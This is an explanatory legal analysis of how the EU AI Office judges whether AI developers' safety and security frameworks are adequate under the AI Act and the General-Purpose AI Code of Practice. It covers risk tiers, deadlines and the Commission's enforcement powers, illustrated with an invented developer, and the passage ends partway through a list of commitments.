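# How the EU AI Office Assesses Whether AI Developers' Safety and Security Frameworks Are Adequate

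## What is being assessed, by whom, and since when?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit the large-scale risks those models create. Most of the big Western developers have committed to doing this by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits these risks across its models, and submits it to the AI Office. The AI Office then has to judge whether the framework is adequate.

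The AI Act has no article on frameworks, so it gives little direct guidance on how to assess them. It contains four short duties and a paragraph on how a developer may show that it meets them. Any finding that a framework is too weak must be based on those provisions.

### Which models, and which duties

The European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that general-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks and be built into a wide range of tools and services. The World Internet Conference (2025) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok as examples. In the AI Act's terms, however, ChatGPT is an "AI system" and the model is a component of it. The Act has separate rules for each.

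The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model and wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models.

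It is debatable how far the duties apply to a powerful model that its developer has trained but not yet released. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for models used purely for internal processes, and models with systemic risk do not qualify for it. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market placement from the AI Act.

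Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 55*, defines "systemic risk" as a risk tied to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes systemic risks more plainly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Its 2026 notice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

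Article 51 sets out two ways a model can enter this class. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints the article as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. The usual way is through high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Compute is a stand-in for capability that a company can calculate without testing the model. A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

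The other way is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can therefore include models that fall below the compute threshold but are just as capable or influential. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

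Article 55(1) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
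- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These obligations are in addition to those of every provider of a general-purpose model, which must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these general requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

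Frameworks mainly address duty (b), which does not specify how much risk is acceptable, how a provider should measure risk, or what it has to write down. The word "adequate" appears only in duty (d), on cybersecurity. Duty (c), on serious incidents, is better defined. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. However, the definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates models.

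### The Code and its signatories

The Code is meant to fill in that outline. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice, and a panel of 13 independent experts drafted this one, as the World Internet Conference reported. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, little more than three weeks before the duties began to apply.

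The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk, and it requires a framework from each company and a report on each model.

Signing is voluntary, and signatories may withdraw at any time. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's updated page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), showed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from the 28 the Commission had listed in April. Eight names had been removed and one added. The Commission does not explain the removals there, but they matter little here because those removed, including Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing, are not leading model developers.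 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still on the list.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. The company accepted that part of the Code promotes safety but called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For frameworks xAI is in the same position as a full signatory. On transparency and copyright it has to prove compliance by other means.

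Meta declined to sign the Code at all, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. It still had not signed in September 2026, and neither had the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. A provider that does not sign must still meet all four duties of Article 55(1) if its model poses systemic risk.

### What a signature does in law

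Article 55(2) offers three ways to show compliance. Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that it meets its duties. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Complying with one offers stronger support than relying on a code, because it gives the provider a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

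A company that follows the Code does not get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give it, so the AI Office has more freedom to disagree with the company. Suppose a company follows the Code to the letter and the Commission still thinks it has badly underestimated a risk. The Code gives the company a recognised way of arguing that it complies, but the Commission remains free to conclude that it does not. If the company had followed a harmonised standard instead, the Commission would have to overturn the presumption to reach that conclusion.

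The EU's legislators removed any doubt on this point in 2026. In recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The same recital points to Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, as a basis for relying on a code. This looks like a slip for Article 55(2), whose own text the Omnibus left alone.)

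In practice the Code matters more than this suggests. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission would therefore find it awkward to argue later that a company that had fully followed the Code had broken the law. A dispute is far more likely to be about whether the company has followed the Code. The confirmation doesn't help the company with that, because it covers the text of the Code and not any framework written under it.

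Article 55(2) makes the Code a means of proving compliance but does not turn its measures into law, so departing from the Code does not automatically breach the AI Act. If the AI Office finds a framework too vague by the Code's standards, the signatory can no longer rely on the Code as proof on that point. To establish a breach, the Commission must still connect the defect to one of the four duties.

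Companies also have practical reasons to sign. In its *General FAQ* (2025) on the Code, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement for providers that adhere to the Code on monitoring that adherence. It also acknowledges that signatories may need time to put every measure in place, and it will not necessarily treat early gaps as broken commitments. Companies that don't sign should expect to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi reported that any fines for signatories were also expected to be smaller.

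An official who monitors adherence to the Code has to assess the quality of a company's framework as well as whether the company follows it. The Code calls for a state-of-the-art framework. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories review both the framework's adequacy, meaning whether its procedures and measures deal effectively with the risks, and their own adherence to it. A company could therefore follow a weak framework perfectly and still fall short of the Code.

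### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, and has no legal existence of its own. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office's staff read frameworks and talk to companies, but the Commission makes formal decisions, such as imposing a fine.

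Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models. National authorities supervise many other parts of the AI Act, but they cannot overrule the Commission on a framework or open their own case against a model's provider under these rules. The Commission alone therefore judges whether a framework is adequate, and much depends on its staffing. The Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the number of posts to the yearly budget negotiations.

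The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers in Articles 75a to 75d, including on-site inspections and the power to make a company's commitments binding. These powers apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but not to the model itself. For example, the AI Office oversees both OpenAI's ChatGPT and the model beneath it, but under different articles, and OpenAI's framework falls under the older rules for models.

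### The timetable

The duties began a year before the power to enforce them. The table combines the dates that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives for providers of general-purpose models with the dates of the Code and the Omnibus.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for models that reach the EU market from this day on |
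| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models from before 2 August 2025 into line |

The Omnibus left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, along with the articles on systemic risk, the four duties and the Commission's powers over model providers. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 for systems in the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Neither problem much affects the supervision of models, because companies can use the Code and the Commission is the only supervisor.

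One amendment does affect the Code of July 2025. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The amendment removed that option, so the Code can no longer become binding that way. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

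The 2027 deadline gives extra time to individual models, not to whole companies, so a provider that has put even one new model with systemic risk on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must already meet all four duties for that model. If the provider has signed the Safety and Security chapter, it also needs a framework that can withstand scrutiny now.

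## What must a signatory's framework contain, and when does the AI Office see it?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what a framework must contain in its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Commitment 1 covers creating a framework (Measure 1.1), implementing it (1.2), updating it (1.3) and giving the AI Office access to it (1.4). Commitment 4 covers deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, which is the decision the framework is meant to guide. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

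A framework must reach the "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. The glossary places this above "best practice", meaning what providers of these models already accept as the best way to handle the risks. In principle, then, a company can't satisfy the Code just by matching its competitors' frameworks.

### The required contents

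Measure 1.1 starts with a general requirement. The framework must give a high-level description of what the company does, and plans to do, to assess and limit systemic risk under the Code. It has to take account of models that the company is still developing or only uses itself, as well as those it offers to customers. It must also contain seven specific elements:

- The trigger points at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations during a model's life, and the reasons for choosing them. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or the moment a model gets access to new tools.
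- The criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the systemic risk tiers, and a justification of both the criteria and how the company uses them.
- A high-level description of the safety and security measures that the company would need once a model reaches each tier.
- Estimates of when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far.
- An account of whether outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to develop, release or use a model, and through what process. Independent external evaluations don't count here. A company that takes no such input can simply say so.
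- A description of who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk.
- The process for updating the framework, including how the company decides that an update is "confirmed", meaning that it has all the internal approvals it needs.

A framework must justify its trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts, and Measure 1.1 expressly requires it to give a reason for each tier it sets. It only needs to describe the safeguards at each tier at a high level, though how little a company can write and still meet that standard is debatable. A framework that names "input filtering" without explaining how the filter works may well be acceptable, because the details belong in a later document on the specific model.

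Suppose a company has four tiers for cyber offence and its best model has reached the second. Its framework must include an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds that tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers. Signatories could discuss such forecasts in their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The AI Office can use the estimate to check whether the company has time to build the next tier's safeguards before it needs them.

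Measure 1.1 refers to Commitment 8 for the allocation of responsibility, which is divided into four jobs. The Code describes one way to assign them that is presumed sufficient if it is appropriate for the risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or products. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance that the work is adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

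On 28 October 2026, the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which analyses Commitment 8 and provides a detailed checklist for defining the four responsibilities. It focuses on these because, according to the paper, they need clarification most. An official can compare a framework's section on responsibilities with that checklist fairly easily, but judging whether a risk tier is in the right place is much harder.

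### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a maximum level of risk. Under Measure 4.1, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify how using them ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The AI Office therefore has to assess the company's reasoning rather than compare its framework with a fixed legal limit.

The company first needs to know which risks to cover. Appendix 1.4 specifies four that every signatory must address:

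- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which arise when a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging, for example by helping people without specialist training to develop a weapon.
- Loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
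- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, across all the kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition. The Code's examples include privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company may use different acceptance criteria for these other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four specified risks. A framework without tiers for harmful manipulation, for example, would not follow Measure 4.1.

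The company must define each tier in terms of what a model can do, although it may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. Each tier must also be measurable. For each risk, at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company always has a plan for the next step up.

In an invented example for biological risk, a company defines a tier as "the model enables people with basic biology training to complete laboratory tasks that they could not complete with a search engine". This describes a capability. To make it measurable, the company might run a trial in which one group of novices uses the model and another uses only the internet, and treat the tier as reached if the first group succeeds twice as often. A tier defined only as "the model gives significant help to malicious actors" would also describe a capability, but two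 evaluators could disagree about whether the same results showed that the model had reached it. The Code does not specify how precise the measurement must be.

The company also has to build in a safety margin. In the example, it could act once the first group succeeds one and a half times as often, rather than waiting until it succeeds twice as often. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must account for three possibilities: the model may become more capable after the test, the test may have missed some of what the model can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

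When a model reaches a tier, the company needs the safeguards it has planned for that tier, and with them in place it may conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can't, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding with the model's development, internal use or release. It must then add safeguards and reassess the risks, and where necessary restrict the model, withhold it or take it off the market.

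### Implementing the framework and checking it

Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to do what its framework describes. It must run the lighter evaluations at the trigger points, monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concerns, it must look more closely. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. In this assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. If it later has reason to think that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, it must repeat the full assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate.

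Measure 1.3 makes the company assess the framework itself. The first such assessment is due within 12 months of placing the model on the market, and then every 12 months. One is due sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence, or will do so. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds:

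- The company is about to change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss indicates that the risks of one of its models are probably unacceptable. The incident may involve a similar model from another company.
- The risks have changed materially, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

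Each assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company asks whether the framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks of its models, given how it develops and offers them now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it records each departure from the framework, the reasons for it and what it must do to follow the framework in future. If it sees a risk of further departures, it must draw up a plan to prevent them.

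After an assessment, the company must make any necessary updates without undue delay. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

The results of the assessment don't automatically go to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. If a company finds that it broke its own rules but decides that the framework needs no changes, it doesn't have to send the AI Office any document about this under that measure. The company must keep track of its key decisions on risk so it can show them to the AI Office on request, but the Office would need to know to ask.

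### The framework, the Model Report and the public summary

The Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires, applies the framework's rules to a single model and explains why the company considers it safe enough to release. In the biology example, the framework defines the tier and outlines the safeguards that go with it. The Model Report gives the trial results, describes the safeguards the company has put in place and their limitations, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

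The Model Report is much more detailed than the framework. It must include:

- a description of the model and how the company expects people to use it;
- a detailed justification for proceeding, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
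- a comparison of the risks with and without the safeguards;
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part.

A good Model Report can't fully make up for a vague framework. If the framework leaves a tier undefined, the company can decide what the tier means after seeing the test results. The framework has to come first so that the company sets its criteria before applying them.

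The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Measure 1.4 gives the Office access to the unredacted framework. Measure 7.7 allows redactions in Model Reports only where national security laws require them. Under Measure 10.2, the company publishes summaries of both documents, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for publication.

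A model needs no public summary if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, it must not create a materially different risk scenario, must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment and had a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. If all of a company's models qualify, it also need not publish a summary of its framework.

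The public version of a framework can differ from the AI Office's version. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* "serves as our publicly available summary" of the company's Safety & Security Framework under the Code. When it released the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. An outsider who finds the public summary vague therefore can't conclude that the AI Office's version is equally vague.

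### From notification to release

The AI Act itself sets the first deadline. Under Article 52(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the compute threshold, according to recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

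Larkfield, an invented signatory, is developing L1, its first model with systemic risk. In the table, Larkfield uses all the time available to it before release.

| Date | What Larkfield does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Allocates compute for L1 and learns that training will exceed 10^25 operations | Nothing yet |
| 15 February 2027 | Notifies the Commission, on the last day of the two-week limit | The notification |
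| 15 March 2027 | Confirms its framework, four weeks after notification | Nothing yet |
| 22 March 2027 | Provides the framework, five business days after confirming it | The unredacted framework |
| 5–30 April 2027 | Evaluates L1 for 20 business days, then completes the full risk assessment in May | Nothing yet |
| 1 June 2027 | Places L1 on the EU market | The Model Report |
| 1 December 2027 | Updates the Model Report after six months | The updated Model Report |
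| 1 June 2028 | Completes its yearly framework assessment | Nothing, unless Larkfield updates the framework or the Office asks |

The Code gives 20 business days for evaluations as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The other limits are firmer, with a few exceptions.

Larkfield might argue in its notification that L1 poses no systemic risk, but it would be unwise to delay the framework while it waits for an answer. The European Commission says that if it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold. Under the Code, the four weeks run from the notification.

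Larkfield could also send the Model Report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and Larkfield provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the risk landscape. The Office may therefore receive the full evaluation results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

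Larkfield must make the six-month update only if L1 is still among its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if L1 has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if L1 counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk Larkfield has identified. Larkfield must also update the report within a reasonable time whenever something materially undermines the case for releasing L1. If Larkfield itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before offering the changed version. In each case, the AI Office gets access within five business days of Larkfield confirming the update.

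Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. Suppose that on 6 September 2027 Larkfield learns that L1 was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must send the AI Office an initial report within five days, by 11 September. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Larkfield must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the breach indicates that L1's risks are unacceptable, Larkfield must also assess its framework straight away instead of waiting until June 2028.

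A model can be "placed on the market" without a public launch. The European Commission counts internal use if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. If Larkfield had used L1 in either of these ways in May, the Model Report would have been due then.

In this example the AI Office has the framework for ten weeks before release, but it could have much less time. The Code also requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and the company then has five business days to send it to the AI Office. A company that releases a model within a few weeks of notification could therefore provide the framework only one week before launch. For a later model, the company may already have a framework, and Measure 1.3 does not say how long before a release the company must confirm an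 update. On a literal reading, it could change a tier the day before launch and tell the AI Office the following week. The Code has no approval step, so a company does not have to wait for the AI Office's opinion before releasing a model.

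## What can the AI Office demand if it finds a framework wanting?

When the AI Office has doubts about a framework, it prefers to start by talking to the company. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. A company can leave these talks without changing anything. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had formal powers, which it may use when the talks aren't enough.

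| Power | Who decides | Precondition | What the provider must do | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | AI Office | None | Nothing specific | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | Any information beyond existing documentation must be necessary for assessing compliance | Supply documents and answers by the deadline | Fine |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Too little information to assess compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Give access to the model | Fine |
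| Requested measures (Article 93(1)) | Commission | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate"; mitigation also needs a worrying evaluation | Take the measure | Fine |
| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | Commission, on the provider's offer | An offer made during structured dialogue | Keep the commitments | The Commission may reopen the case |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to reply | Pay | The Commission can enforce payment |

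*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the requests, evaluations and measures as an escalating sequence. However, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act without first evaluating a model or requesting a measure.

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented signatory with a model called L1, files a framework on 22 March 2027 with one tier for each of the four specified risks, and none of the tiers is measurable. The tier for biological risk is "the model gives significant help to malicious actors". The AI Office objects in informal talks in April, but Larkfield launches L1 on 1 June with the framework unchanged. If the Office had taken formal steps before the launch, Larkfield could have argued that the AI Act did not yet apply to L1, because Article 2(8) excludes development before a model is placed on the market.

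### Monitoring, complaints and requests for information

The AI Office may take "the necessary actions" under Article 89 to monitor compliance, including adherence to codes of practice (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). Larkfield has already sent in its framework, as the Code requires, so the Office can find the problem just by reading it.

A downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, also has the right to complain that the model's provider has broken the AI Act. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions allegedly broken and give reasons. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) offers a form and accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

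Such complaints are unlikely to reveal many vague frameworks. A start-up that builds a laboratory assistant on L1 would normally see only the public summary of Larkfield's framework, if Larkfield has published one. Larkfield's staff know much more, and they can report anonymously through the Commission's separate whistleblower tool. National market surveillance authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

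The first formal demand would probably be a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the possible fines, specify what information is required, and set a deadline. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

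The Commission could ask Larkfield which test result would count as "significant help", who decides whether L1 has reached the tier, and what part the tier played in the decision to release L1. It could also ask for Larkfield's internal records of its key risk decisions, and later for its yearly assessment of the framework, which the Code doesn't require Larkfield to send unless asked.

Larkfield might reply that its staff do use a numerical threshold but left it out of the framework. It could then fix the problem by adding the threshold. Or it might reply that it has no threshold and relies on its experts' judgement. That would fully answer the question, so the Commission could not fine Larkfield for withholding information, but it would also be evidence that Larkfield has not assessed the risk properly. Article 91 does not let the Commission order Larkfield to write a better tier in either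 case.

Refusing to answer, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can lead to a fine. Article 101 sets the same maximum for this as for the other breaches it lists. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security incidents after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Christoph suggests that the Office use this power more routinely, by asking every signatory to show how it is meeting its commitments. That would uncover weak tiers before other companies started to treat them as normal.

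### Evaluating the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess compliance, if the information it has obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal warning from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first but doesn't need its consent. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

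If Larkfield has admitted that it has no threshold, the AI Office would struggle to claim that it needs an evaluation to assess compliance on that point. It could still evaluate L1 to investigate the biological risk. The evaluators might run the kind of trial that Larkfield should have described in its framework, comparing novices who use L1 with novices who use only the internet.

The Office would learn from that trial how dangerous L1 is, but not whether Larkfield's framework is adequate. Even if L1 proved harmless, Larkfield would still have no measurable tier for its next model. The distinction matters because one of the Commission's later powers depends on the results of an evaluation.

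### The gap in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out three kinds of measure that the Commission may request from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level;
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

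These are called requests, but a provider that doesn't comply with one can face a fine.

The obvious request would be for Larkfield to rewrite its tiers so that they are measurable. That change would serve to comply with Article 55, but point (a) covers only Articles 53 and 54. Those articles deal with other matters, such as documentation, copyright and the representative that a non-EU provider must appoint in the EU. The Commission could use point (a) to demand better technical documentation for L1 under Article 53, but that wouldn't change the tiers, which belong in the framework.

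The Digital Omnibus did not close this gap. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 93.

Larkfield would have good arguments for reading the wording literally. Article 91 expressly covers documents drawn up under Article 55, so the legislators knew how to include that article. Article 55 also describes its duties as applying "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows.

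The structure of Article 93 also supports Larkfield. Mitigating systemic risk is one of the duties in Article 55. If point (a) covered that article, the Commission could request mitigation measures at any time as a way of complying with it, and point (b)'s requirement of a worrying evaluation would be pointless.

The Commission's best reply is recital 164 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), under which compliance with providers' obligations should be enforceable "through requests to take appropriate measures", with no exception for Article 55. The Commission could add that the literal reading has an odd result. Because point (c) doesn't require an evaluation and isn't limited to particular articles, on that reading the Commission could ask Larkfield to take L1 off the market over a breach of Article 55, but could not make the much milder request that it rewrite a paragraph.

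The literal reading still seems stronger. A recital can help to interpret an article of EU law but can't override it. This recital also mentions "risk mitigation measures in the case of identified systemic risks", which fits the separate route in point (b). If the Commission fined Larkfield for refusing a rewrite it had requested under point (a) alone, it would run a serious risk of losing in court.

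The AI Office can still informally ask a company to rewrite its framework. Many companies would probably agree, but the gap in the Office's formal powers matters when one refuses.

### Mitigation measures and market restrictions

If the evaluation showed that novices succeed three times as often with L1 as with the internet alone, the Commission might have the "serious and substantiated concern" that point (b) requires. It could then ask Larkfield to filter dangerous biology questions more strictly or to limit who can use L1 for laboratory work.

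It is less clear whether the Commission could also ask for measurable tiers, because Article 93 doesn't define "mitigation measures". The Commission could argue that a tier is part of the mitigation, since Larkfield's safeguards only take effect once a model reaches it. Larkfield could answer that its filters and access limits reduce risk, while a tier is a way of assessing it. The Commission would have a better chance of winning this argument if it asked for a tier together with the safeguards that the tier triggers.

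If the evaluation finds little risk, the Commission can't use point (b), no matter how vague the framework is. This is a serious weakness, because a framework is meant to prepare a company for models more capable than the ones it has.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, includes point (c) among those powers. The Commission could ask Larkfield for something narrower than a complete withdrawal, such as keeping L1 away from new customers until the tiers are measurable. It would still have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate. That would be difficult if the only problem was the framework's wording, and much easier if Larkfield had released a dangerous model because its tier was too vague to stop the launch. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings.

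### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information or access to a model, or asks the provider to take a measure. Before an access request, the purpose of the dialogue under Article 92 is to gather more information about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other procedures. Articles 91 and 93 don't specify what the dialogue should cover. None of the three articles sets a time limit for it, and Article 101 sets no fine for declining an invitation.

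An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the time limit for imposing a fine under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission normally has five years from the day of a breach, or from the day a continuing breach ends. A request for information also restarts the five years, although the total can't normally exceed ten. Larkfield would therefore gain little by dragging out the talks in the hope that time would run out.

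Article 93(3) has the more important effect. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue that precedes a request for measures, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

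This may be the best way to get a precise tier into Larkfield's framework. It requires no evaluation, and the gap in point (a) doesn't affect it. Larkfield might offer to:

- treat the biological tier as reached when novices succeed twice as often with L1 as with the internet alone;
- act once they succeed one and a half times as often, to leave a safety margin;
- have specified safeguards working before it offers any model that reaches this lower level;
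- define similarly measurable tiers for the other three risks by 30 September 2027.

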